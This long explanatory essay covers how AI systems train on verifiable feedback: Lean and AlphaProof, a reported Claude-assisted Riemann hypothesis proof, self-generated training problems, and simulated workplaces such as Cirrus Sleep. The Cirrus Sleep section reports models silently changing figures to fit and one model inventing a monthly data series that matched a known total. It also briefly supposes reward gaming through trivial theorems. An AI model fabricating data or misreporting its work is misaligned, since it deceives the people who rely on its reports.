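Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. It began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software, according to the Hindustan Times. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks every step of a finished proof against a few basic axioms.

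Suppose someone wants to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. Lean displays the current state of the proof, which starts as a single goal. The user types commands called tactics. One tactic assumes the premise and adds it to the list of known facts. Another splits the goal in two, so the user has to prove Q and then P. Both follow from the known facts, and the proof is complete when no goals are left. If the user types a tactic that doesn't apply, Lean returns an error.

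In a proof assistant such as Lean, the proof state corresponds to the board, a tactic to a move, and a state with no goals left to a win. Mathematicians noticed the resemblance before AI developers made much use of it. Hartnett reported in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* (2020) that people who worked in Lean compared it to a video game and found it hard to stop. But too little mathematics had been formalized. A Google engineer told him that people had translated far less than a thousandth of one percent of mathematics into a form that such systems could use.

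A shortage of problems matters more in mathematics than in chess. Every chess game starts from the same position, and self-play supplies an opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner. In Lean, each theorem is a new starting position and there is no opponent, so someone has to supply the theorems.

### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares proving a theorem to a single-player game "in a perfectly simulated environment". A network with 3 billion weights proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a search tries the tactics in Lean. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, which rewards short proofs. When a goal splits into parts, only the longest part counts, so finishing two parts that take three and seven steps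 scores −7.

Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof first learned from a lot of human work. Its network was trained to predict code and mathematical text, and then trained on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written by people in Lean. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand proofs and generated a hundred million more, but they count whole proofs rather than steps, so the two accounts are hard to compare directly.

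To get enough problems, DeepMind had experts translate about 2,500 into Lean by hand, then used these translations to train a version of its Gemini language model to do the same. The model turned about 1 million problems written in ordinary mathematical language into 80 million formal ones, with many versions of each. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, it translated only 60% correctly at the first attempt.

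Mistranslated problems did little damage to AlphaProof's training, although wrong questions would do serious damage in most kinds of training. Even a mistranslated problem is a definite mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it, and Lean would check the result. Only successful attempts updated the network. AlphaProof's own proofs made up 90% of the training examples, and the rest came from Mathlib. Translating the problems took about 100,000 chip-days, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof spent practising on them.

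At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate DeepMind system handled geometry, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean, because a mistranslation, though harmless in training, would invalidate a solution in an exam.

The three solutions each took two to three days, because AlphaProof kept training during the competition. For each hard problem, a language model generated hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof practised on these until it could solve the original. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, it solved 28% with two minutes on one chip for each problem and 56% with 500 chip-days of this practice.

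AlphaProof was much weaker at combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Even with the extra practice, it solved 20% of past Olympiad problems in that subject, compared with 76% in number theory. The translation model had also done worst on combinatorics, with a success rate of 33%, compared with 77% in number theory. AlphaProof may have struggled partly because it had fewer good combinatorics problems to practise on.

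### The Riemann hypothesis, imagined and proved

The Riemann hypothesis is the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, has a real part of exactly one half. The zeta function is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers.

Schaul imagined a closed system that proves the Riemann hypothesis. It contains an agent, a proof checker such as Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection of lemmas, which are smaller results that help to prove larger ones. The agent earns one point for each new proof of a theorem or conjecture in the first collection. It earns nothing for the lemmas themselves, but good lemmas make later proofs easier, so over time it learns to break problems up and to state lemmas it can reuse. An outside observer switches the system off once a proof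 of the Riemann hypothesis appears.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, which Understanding AI estimates is more Lean code than people have ever written. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof as correct the next day.

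Several independent programs could check the proof's 17 million lines, which nobody could have read in a day. One accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes and another in 28 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A proof in Lean can still mislead if it proves a subtly different statement or assumes what it should prove. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, therefore confirmed that the statement was the one in Mathlib and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. By contrast, mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared months earlier.

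The checker worked much as Schaul had imagined, and so did the accumulation of intermediate results on the way to a famous theorem. But the system was not closed. Riemann supplied the conjecture, and generations of mathematicians had shown why it mattered by proving what would follow from it. They had also written the literature from which Claude learned mathematics.

People had also built Mathlib, the library on which the proof directly depends. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how David Loeffler and Michael Stoll added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to it. Much of the work of translating mathematics into Lean is slow and done by volunteers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers who spent a few spare hours at weekends on pieces of the prime number theorem, following a plan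 by the mathematician Alex Kontorovich.

Alpöge also chose the approach. He had spent years preparing for the problem and said that he "guided us to the right situation" before Claude began to outpace him, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle*. Claude then contributed much of the mathematics. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude suggested how long to make a chain of theta lifts, a technique for moving between different kinds of mathematical object. Alpöge acknowledged that he had not mastered some of the mathematics in the finished proof.

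An earlier attempt gives some idea of what Claude could do with less direction. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, had instead raised the proven minimum share of zeros that lie where the hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself check its work, while the staff offered little beyond encouragement. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said at the time that none of these approaches could lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

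Alpöge's guidance may explain why the November attempt succeeded. But the two attempts also differed in method and perhaps in the version of Claude, so they can't show how much a mathematician's guidance helped. The attempts also show that a judgement about what AI can't do may quickly go out of date.

### OpenAI's October results

OpenAI's results from the previous month are better evidence of breadth than a single proof, which could reflect an unusually well-prepared mathematician and a problem that happened to suit the model. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a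 single prompt.

The model therefore made progress on roughly 9% of the problems with very little guidance. A low success rate does less harm in mathematics than in surgery, because a failed attempt uses only computing time, provided that someone can tell it from a success. The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. The others needed a different kind of review. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean catches.

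OpenAI also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of Riemann's conjecture, on the same day. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime, told the Hindustan Times that the proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. A closed system with a large enough library could in principle make such discoveries, because the ideas it would need to combine already exist.

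### Which theorems are worth proving

A perfect verifier removes the feedback problem only for questions that can be stated mathematically. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations engineers use to describe moving fluids. A proof can establish what follows from those equations, but not whether they describe the fuel in a particular rocket.

Even within mathematics, the verifier doesn't help choose problems. A system could earn unlimited reward in Lean by proving that 2 + 3 = 5, then that 2 + 4 = 6, and so on. Schaul's imaginary system avoids this because its builders choose which theorems earn points, and AlphaProof avoided it because people had written the million problems behind its training set. Software can vary such problems and pick those of a suitable difficulty, but difficulty is a poor guide to importance, since even an unimportant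 problem, such as multiplying two enormous numbers by hand, can be difficult.

Mathematicians also want more from a proof than to know that a statement is true. They build theories, sets of concepts that explain why many statements are true and suggest new ones. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof worked with a fixed library of concepts, and leave open how an AI system could learn mathematical taste. It is still unclear whether Claude developed new theory for the Riemann hypothesis. Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

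Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. He intends to simplify the argument and write it up so that other mathematicians can learn from it. Lean would also have accepted 17 million lines of correct but pointless arithmetic, so he can't use it to identify which parts they will find useful.

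## How systems generate new problems for themselves

AlphaProof trained on variants of about a million problems that people had written. A system that wrote its own problems wouldn't need such a collection, but those it wrote would have to be useful for training.

### What makes a problem interesting

For a learner, an interesting problem is one that it sometimes solves and can learn from. The simplest measure is the success rate, which should be near one half. As in the date exercise, some attempts must succeed and others fail. If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes 8 independent attempts, the chance of seeing both results is

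1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

Here p⁸ is the chance that every attempt succeeds, and (1 − p)⁸ is the chance that every attempt fails.

| Success rate | Chance of a useful signal from 8 attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% |

Eight is a realistic number. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used eight when training a model on questions the model had written itself.

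A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as a model improves, because the model solves the easier problems almost every time and stops learning from them. The hardest problems give it almost no signal at first, and improvement brings some of them within reach only if the set also contains problems of intermediate difficulty. A developer can instead use more computing power to make more attempts at each hard problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 64 raises the chance of a signal from 8% to 47%, but takes eight times as much computing power.

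Success rate can also mislead. A model that predicts the toss of a fair coin is right half the time, and practice cannot improve that rate. Regret, the gap between the learner's score and the best achievable score, avoids this mistake. It is zero for the coin and for a maze with no exit, because no learner could do better. If the learner escapes from a maze 30% of the time and a perfect player always escapes, the regret is 70 percentage points. However, designers rarely know the best achievable score and have to estimate it.

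Learning progress is the change in the learner's success rate with recent practice. If the success rate in the maze has risen from 20% to 30% over the last thousand attempts, learning progress is 10 percentage points. For the coin, it stays around zero. This measure can be calculated without knowing the best possible score, but it takes repeated testing, and it misses problems where practice raises the success rate only after a long delay.

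### Environments that change with the learner

POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues at Uber presented in 2019, evolves environments and agents together. The agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and the environments are obstacle courses. POET starts with one walker on nearly flat ground. It copies the course with random changes, such as a wider gap or a taller stump, and keeps the copy only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers. It also gives priority to courses that differ from earlier ones. Each walker trains on its own course, but POET regularly tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

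These exchanges helped in unplanned ways. One walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground on one knee. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them, and when POET moved the descendant back to the flat course, it beat the original walker. Wang and colleagues found that walkers failed on POET's hardest courses when trained on them directly, or when trained with a conventional curriculum that made a course steadily harder until it matched the target.

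In PAIRED, by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), one program designs a maze and two agents try to solve it. The designer is rewarded for estimated regret, which is the second agent's score minus the first agent's score. The second agent is also rewarded when this difference is large, and the first agent is rewarded when it is small. A designer rewarded only for defeating the first agent would wall off the exit. In PAIRED, walling off the exit brings the designer no reward, because both agents fail. The designer does best with mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet.

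Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), extends this approach to two-player games, where difficulty depends on the opponent as well as the environment. His method, MAESTRO, keeps a population of opponents and stores the levels on which the learner had high regret against each one. It has to consider opponents and levels together because the hardest opponent on average and the hardest level on average don't necessarily make the hardest combination. As training went on, MAESTRO chose laser-tag arenas with more walls and racetracks with more sharp turns.

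DeepMind applied automatic problem selection on a much larger scale to train its Adaptive Agent (2023). Software generated three-dimensional worlds, each with a goal and a set of rules, some of them hidden. A rule might determine, for example, which objects change into something else when they touch. The software could produce more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the training favoured those near the limit of the agent's ability. Afterwards, the agent could work out the rules of an unfamiliar task by experimenting for a few minutes, about as fast as people did, without any change to its weights.

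Still, all 10⁴⁰ tasks use the same set of parts. POET can widen a gap but can't add a locked door, and the Adaptive Agent's worlds will never include documents such as tax returns. Many of the possible tasks are also near-duplicates, and measuring learning progress doesn't distinguish the tasks that matter from those that don't. For example, an agent that has learned to collect two pieces of wood can make real progress by learning to collect three, then four.

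OMNI, by Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), uses a language model to avoid near-duplicate tasks. Given a list of tasks the agent already does well, the model selects others that would be interestingly different. The agent then practises the selected tasks on which it is making progress. In a simple survival game, agents trained this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen by learning progress alone. In a successor, OMNI-EPIC (2024), the language model also writes the code for new environments, so the stock of parts is no longer fixed. But the judgement of what is interesting comes from the human writing that the language model was trained on.

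### Absolute Zero

A language model can also write the problems it trains on. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write programming exercises and then solve them. Suppose the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds one, and chooses 3 as the input. A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, computes the output, 7. The model can then practise by predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that makes the program produce 7, or reconstructing the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The interpreter checks each answer. It also screens out programs that crash or give different outputs on two runs.

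For each exercise it writes, the model earns a reward equal to the share of its own attempts at solving it that fail, except that it earns nothing if they all fail. An exercise it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves four times in eight earns 0.5. Zhao and colleagues gave the model only one example to start from, a program that returns its input.

The training raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on coding and mathematics benchmarks by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter version, 10.2 for the 7-billion version and 13.2 for the 14-billion version. The 7-billion version's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training used only coding exercises. On exercises like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the other two were still improving.

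The variety of the exercises seems to have mattered more than their precise difficulty. When Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for writing suitably difficult exercises and trained it only to solve them, its score fell by just 1.4 points. It fell by 3 points when they stopped prompting the model with its earlier exercises and a request for something different.

Absolute Zero is a closed system, like AlphaZero, but the Qwen models it starts from had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. Its results also look less impressive beside those of a conventionally trained model. Starting from the general version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Absolute Zero reached an average score of 46.8, while Alibaba's instruction-trained version scored 46.7. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested both models on other benchmarks in *On the Generalization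 Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. Absolute Zero solved 5% of a set of logic puzzles and 33% of a set of hard mathematics problems, while Alibaba's version solved 18% and 50%. The models were trained too differently for this to be a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the skills gained from self-written code exercises were patchy.

### R-Zero

Most questions don't come with an interpreter that can compute the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a majority vote. They made two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

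1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those for which between three and seven answers agreed. This completes one round.

A majority vote works when correct answers agree and mistakes are scattered. If four attempts give 12 and the other six give six different numbers, the vote selects 12, which is probably right. If three attempts give the correct answer and five make the same mistake, the vote selects the mistake and training reinforces it. This is more likely with harder questions, which the Challenger is meant to write.

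Huang and colleagues tracked a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 over four rounds of training and used Google's Gemini to check the majority answers. Before training, the model's average mathematics score was 42.6.

| Round | Average mathematics score | Majority answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth round undid more than the second and third had added. Larger models went through more rounds before declining, while a version with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after one.

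Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline. The smallest model got worse when 71% of its majority answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect a loss of variety like that in model collapse. They also tried using a single model to both write and answer the questions, and its score peaked in the first round. They think a model answering its own questions is too confident about mistakes it made when writing them. Absolute Zero also used a single model for both roles but didn't decline in this way, probably because the interpreter supplied the answers.

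### Adding examples, documents and tools

A small amount of human data delays the plateau. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) adapted the R-Zero loop into a system they call R-Few. They gave the Challenger up to five human-written questions each time it wrote a new one, and trained the Solver on the human questions too. These came from 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web.

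In SPICE, a system by Liu and colleagues, the Challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. The Solver has to answer without seeing the passage, so the Challenger can draw on information that the Solver may not have. R-Zero's Challenger lacks this advantage. Given a passage about the solar system, an early version of SPICE's Challenger wrote a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. A later version wrote a problem about an alien planet with a moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and the Solver had to work out how far away the star was.

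Yu and colleagues compare the results, taking the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the SPICE paper. Each score is an average over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

| System | Help from outside during training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No further training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 |
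| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few | About 12,000 human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 human questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did slightly better when trained on self-written questions combined with 5% of the human-written ones than on all the human-written questions, but the smaller model still did best with the full human set. R-Zero's lead over Absolute Zero is little evidence that it is the better method, because Liu and colleagues found Absolute Zero ahead for the 4-billion-parameter model on somewhat different benchmarks.

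The paper's own experiments isolate the effect of the documents more cleanly. The 4-billion-parameter model started at 35.8 and reached 40.7 without documents and 43.9 with them, so the self-play loop alone produced about three-fifths of the gain. Training with mathematical documents alone gave the best mathematics score and the worst general reasoning score, while documents on general subjects did the opposite. The model had been trained on much of the web, so the passages were probably not all new to it, and part of the benefit may have come from hiding the text from the Solver rather than from new facts in it.

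Liu and colleagues also compared rules for rewarding the Challenger while keeping the rest of SPICE the same. Absolute Zero's rule, which gives higher rewards for questions that the Solver rarely gets right, led to a score of 40.7. A rule that rewarded all questions equally unless the Solver always or never succeeded led to 41.4, and R-Zero's rule led to 43.6. Their own rule, which gives the highest reward when half the Solver's answers are correct, led to 44.9. This fits the arithmetic of eight attempts, though the top two rules differ by only 1.3 points.

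Other systems give the model tools. *Agent0* (2025) trains one agent to set tasks and another to solve them with tools. As the solver gets better at using tools, the first agent is pushed to set harder tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) connects both roles to a search engine. It starts without human-written training questions, but every search can bring in facts that the model never learned, so the system isn't closed.

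Neither an interpreter nor a vote can settle the right answer when the task is to write an essay or give advice. For such tasks, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a Judge, a model that scores the Solver's responses. If the Judge stays fixed, the Solver stops improving once it has learned everything the Judge can distinguish. *J-Zero* therefore retrains the Judge in every round on pairs of responses, choosing the better one based on how the models produced it, not on the Judge's own score. It treats the Solver's response as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. It also treats a response built from answers to smaller parts of a task as better than one written in a single go.

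J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the systems that Chu and colleagues compared it with declined after two. On average it beat them by 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without. The early plateaus of 2025 were therefore partly caused by how the systems were designed. The "zero data" in the full title refers to the tasks, though, and the Judge began as a published reward model that had already learned which responses people tend to prefer. This would still count as self-improvement under the definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), which allows outside judges and teachers as long as the loop runs without continuing human supervision. The rules for ranking responses could also fail, because the Judge learns to prefer length if a response assembled from parts is longer but no better.

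### How much a model loses by marking its own work

Qi and colleagues measured how much better these loops would do with trustworthy answers. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Anna says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that both of them are knights. If Ben were telling the truth, Anna would be a knight and her statement would be true, which would make Ben a knave. So Ben must be a knave, and Anna is a knight because her statement is true. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

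The model received puzzles without solutions. It wrote eight answers to each and checked every answer 16 times. In the main setting, an answer counted as correct if it passed at least 60% of its checks and as wrong if it failed at least 60%. Training then made the answers counted as correct more likely relative to those counted as wrong. For comparison, Qi and colleagues ran the same procedure but used the true solutions to judge the answers. They trained on small puzzles and tested on puzzles with two to eight people.

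| Training of Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Own verdicts | True solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round, puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Two rounds, 2–3 people and then 4–5 | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Asking the model to revise its answers after criticizing them gave 42.2%, and three rounds on the small puzzles gave 44.1%. None of these methods matched even one round with true solutions. On the largest puzzles, with six to eight people, the two-round method raised accuracy from 10% to 21% with the model's own verdicts and to 28% with true solutions.

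The timing of the true solutions made a large difference. A model that marked its own work on the small puzzles and received true solutions only for the larger ones also reached 53.3%, so self-marking in the first round did not lower its score. In the reverse order, the best result was 48.0%. A model's own marking may be good enough on problems it mostly solves, and developers could save true solutions for problems near the limit of its ability.

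The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma improved from 47.5% to 52.8% with self-criticism, close to the 53.6% it reached with one round of true solutions. The 1-billion version gained almost nothing from self-criticism. Size alone may not determine whether a model can do without true solutions, however. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters improved from 17.3% to 19.4% with self-criticism and to 30.6% with true solutions. Self-criticism therefore produced about a sixth of the gain that true solutions did, compared with more than half for the smaller 4-billion version of Gemma.

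One reason for failure was that the models rejected many correct answers. Given 50 correct answers, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model approved 26 and the 1-billion-parameter model approved 16. Gains were also small on broader mathematical and scientific questions, some of which called for proofs or other answers that are hard to check. Training on 20,000 of these questions raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on a standard mathematics test by 1.6 points, and doubling the number of questions didn't help much.

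Qi and colleagues also gave the model 32 attempts at each puzzle. Before training, it solved 78.0% of them at least once. After three rounds of self-marking it solved 78.8%, although its success rate on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%. Training made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve sometimes, but added almost no new ones. They didn't report the same figures for training with true solutions, so the experiment can't show whether that would have helped the model solve more new puzzles.

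A program rather than the model generated the puzzles, so the gap measures the harm from unreliable verdicts, not from bad problems. A system that also writes its own problems can introduce more errors.

### Is open-ended generation essential?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI. They call a system open-ended for an observer if its output stays both novel and learnable. The output is novel if later output eventually becomes harder to predict from what the observer has seen so far, and learnable if seeing more of the history makes it easier to predict. Television static isn't open-ended because watching more of it doesn't help an observer predict it. A fixed dataset isn't either, because it stops being novel once the observer has learned it. AlphaGo was open-ended within the narrow field of Go, since its moves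 surprised experts, who then studied them and improved.

The argument is that a superhuman system must discover things that people don't know and could learn from, so training a model once on a fixed dataset won't be enough. This is persuasive about what such a system would have to produce, but less persuasive as a claim that the system must set its own problems. Self-written problems may have helped train the model behind OpenAI's October results, but people chose the open questions that made those results matter.

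The main objection to self-generated training is that a model can write only problems within what it already knows. Liu and colleagues argue similarly that self-generated tasks are limited by the model's original coverage, which is a compressed form of its training text. R-Zero's decline and the flat result over 32 attempts are consistent with this objection.

But writing a problem takes much less knowledge than solving it. A model can write a program that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and pose the problem of how many steps it takes to get from 27 to 1. The model doesn't need to know that the answer is 111, because running the program gives the count. It can then use the solution in harder problems, much as AlphaProof worked up to an Olympiad problem through easier variants. In code and mathematics, the objection therefore applies more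 to which subjects a model poses problems about than to how far it can advance in them.

The objection is much stronger for facts, because neither a majority vote nor a retrained Judge can supply the result of a drug trial that nobody has run. Documents and search engines help if somebody has already recorded the answer.

None of these experiments with language models that wrote their own tasks used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and most ran for only a few hundred training steps. Larger models gained more in Absolute Zero and began to decline later in R-Zero, so the plateaus are poor evidence of what leading developers could achieve with the same methods. Scaling up is less likely to remove the need for a reliable verifier. An interpreter can check a program by running it, but it can't check whether a letter to an angry customer is good, so developers still pay people to build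 such tasks and decide how to grade them.

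## Simulated workplaces used to train AI agents

AI developers now buy or build simulated workplaces to train agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks in many steps. To let an agent practise a finance manager's job, the workplace has to include a ledger, a payroll, colleagues' emails and some way of telling good work from bad. Programming exercises need less setup because a Python interpreter can mark them.

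### Inside Cirrus Sleep

Turing, a firm that sells training data to AI developers, created a fictional pillow company called Cirrus Sleep. The Atlantic described it in December 2026 in an article about invented businesses where AI agents practise. These businesses have performance reviews, workplace disputes and office gossip, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, a radio station's summary of the article. Employees at Cirrus Sleep often burn out and rarely take time off, and the article raises the concern that AI systems could pick up unhealthy norms from such workplaces.

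*Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) is Turing's own account of its simulated company, Cirrus Sleep. The company consists of more than 1,100 files from its first financial year, including accounts, contracts, payroll, board papers and a year of Slack messages. Finance and operations professionals wrote more than 500 tasks for it. Turing presents Cirrus Sleep mainly as a test, but Weichsel, who leads the project, builds such companies both to evaluate and to train models.

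An agent might have to explain why the revenue in Cirrus Sleep's books differs from the sales its online shop recorded. The environment holds the company's files and the programs for opening them in a container, an isolated software package that a developer can copy thousands of times and reset after each attempt. The agent gets written instructions and tools for searching messages, reading files and editing spreadsheets. When it submits its report, a verifier compares the report with a rubric, a list of criteria the agent never sees. Turing's *Structure the next generation of model reasoning* describes containers with built-in commands for fetching a task, resetting the environment and scoring the result.

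If the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the report meets four, the reward is 0.4. Partial credit is useful in long tasks, where a model may never produce a perfect report, because reports that meet two, four and five criteria receive different rewards and training can favour the best.

The experts made most of the company's records agree, so the payroll matches the staff list and the accounts match the bank statements. Because real companies have discrepancies, the experts also left some in. The books and the online shop have different order counts, both correct for their own purposes, and the rubric specifies which one each answer should use. Several tasks include figures based on orders that don't exist in the shop's records. Strong models pointed this out, while weaker ones missed it or changed the figures to fit without saying so.

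In another failure, a model needed monthly customer figures that the company didn't have, so it invented a smooth series that added up to the correct annual total. A verifier that checked only the total would have rewarded this, but the rubric caught it because some of its criteria covered where the figures came from.

In September 2026, Turing published scores for six models on 40 of the tasks. The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged 41.3 out of 100. Five tasks had no score of 25 or higher, and only two had a score above 80. Models of that generation therefore still had plenty to learn from the tasks.

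Before Turing releases a task, several language models look for faults in it, such as instructions that contradict the files, and human experts settle any disputes. The models sometimes reported nonexistent faults because they couldn't take in enough of the files at once. Some of the experts' reference answers also failed the experts' own rubrics. Turing found that another set of tasks cost more to validate than to build.

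### Who builds environments and what they cost

More than 35 companies had started selling training environments by January 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. Around the same time, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. They found that older data suppliers such as Surge and Turing had entered the market, and that AI companies were doing more of the work themselves. Software companies such as Salesforce are natural partners because they know the unusual cases in their own products best.

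| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its verifier | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Supply contract, per quarter | Often hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars |

An environment costs roughly four to five times as much if the supplier agrees to sell it to only one customer. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop its ChatGPT agent. At $20,000 each, these would cost several million dollars. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is small compared with the roughly $19 billion of computing that Barber and Denain expected OpenAI to use for research and development in 2026.

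Much of the money pays for experts' time. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, one supplier said its experts worked 2.5 million hours in a single quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time. Former lawyers, bankers and consultants recreate the cases they used to handle. One mock lawsuit, over a death in an assisted-living facility, has more than 100 invented documents, including a death certificate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that the start-up Plato pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. The training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on data from real companies to build similar environments.

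Environments are hard to count because suppliers use the word differently. A copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often contains only one, since preparing another piece of code takes little work.

A task stays useful only while the model sometimes fails it. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted an initial success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested discarding a task when the rate reached about 70%. The workplace can last longer than its tasks. Turing plans to extend Cirrus Sleep to four or five financial years, with downturns and changes of leadership, and can set new tasks in each year. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes reusing coding environments by planting new faults in them, rewriting their tasks and making existing ones harder.

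Adding more data to a simulated workplace can also make an old task difficult again. *ProgAgent* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same tasks in environments of four sizes. The model solved 95% of tasks at least once in eight attempts in the smallest environment, but only 42% in the largest. Each request to a tool returned a limited amount of data, so a bigger company required many more requests. With two other ways of using the tools, the model's success rate stayed above 87% at every size. The larger environments had mostly made one way of using the tools impractical, so a developer who added data to refresh an old task might teach the model little about the job beyond using the tools differently.

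### Mechanize's case for specialist builders

Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments, argues that full-time specialists should make them. *Sweatshop data is over*, by the company's founders Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), contends that low-paid contractors could label data for early chatbots but can't teach a model to run a large software system. An infrastructure engineer has to foresee failures, attacks and bottlenecks that a simple test never triggers. Much of that knowledge is tacit, so someone with it must spend months turning it into tasks.

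The founders support this by comparing AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3. DeepMind used more computing power to train AlphaGo Zero than OpenAI used for GPT-3, but AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and computer code. The founders conclude that the choice of training material matters more than AI researchers used to think, and that a model trained on narrow environments will have narrow skills.

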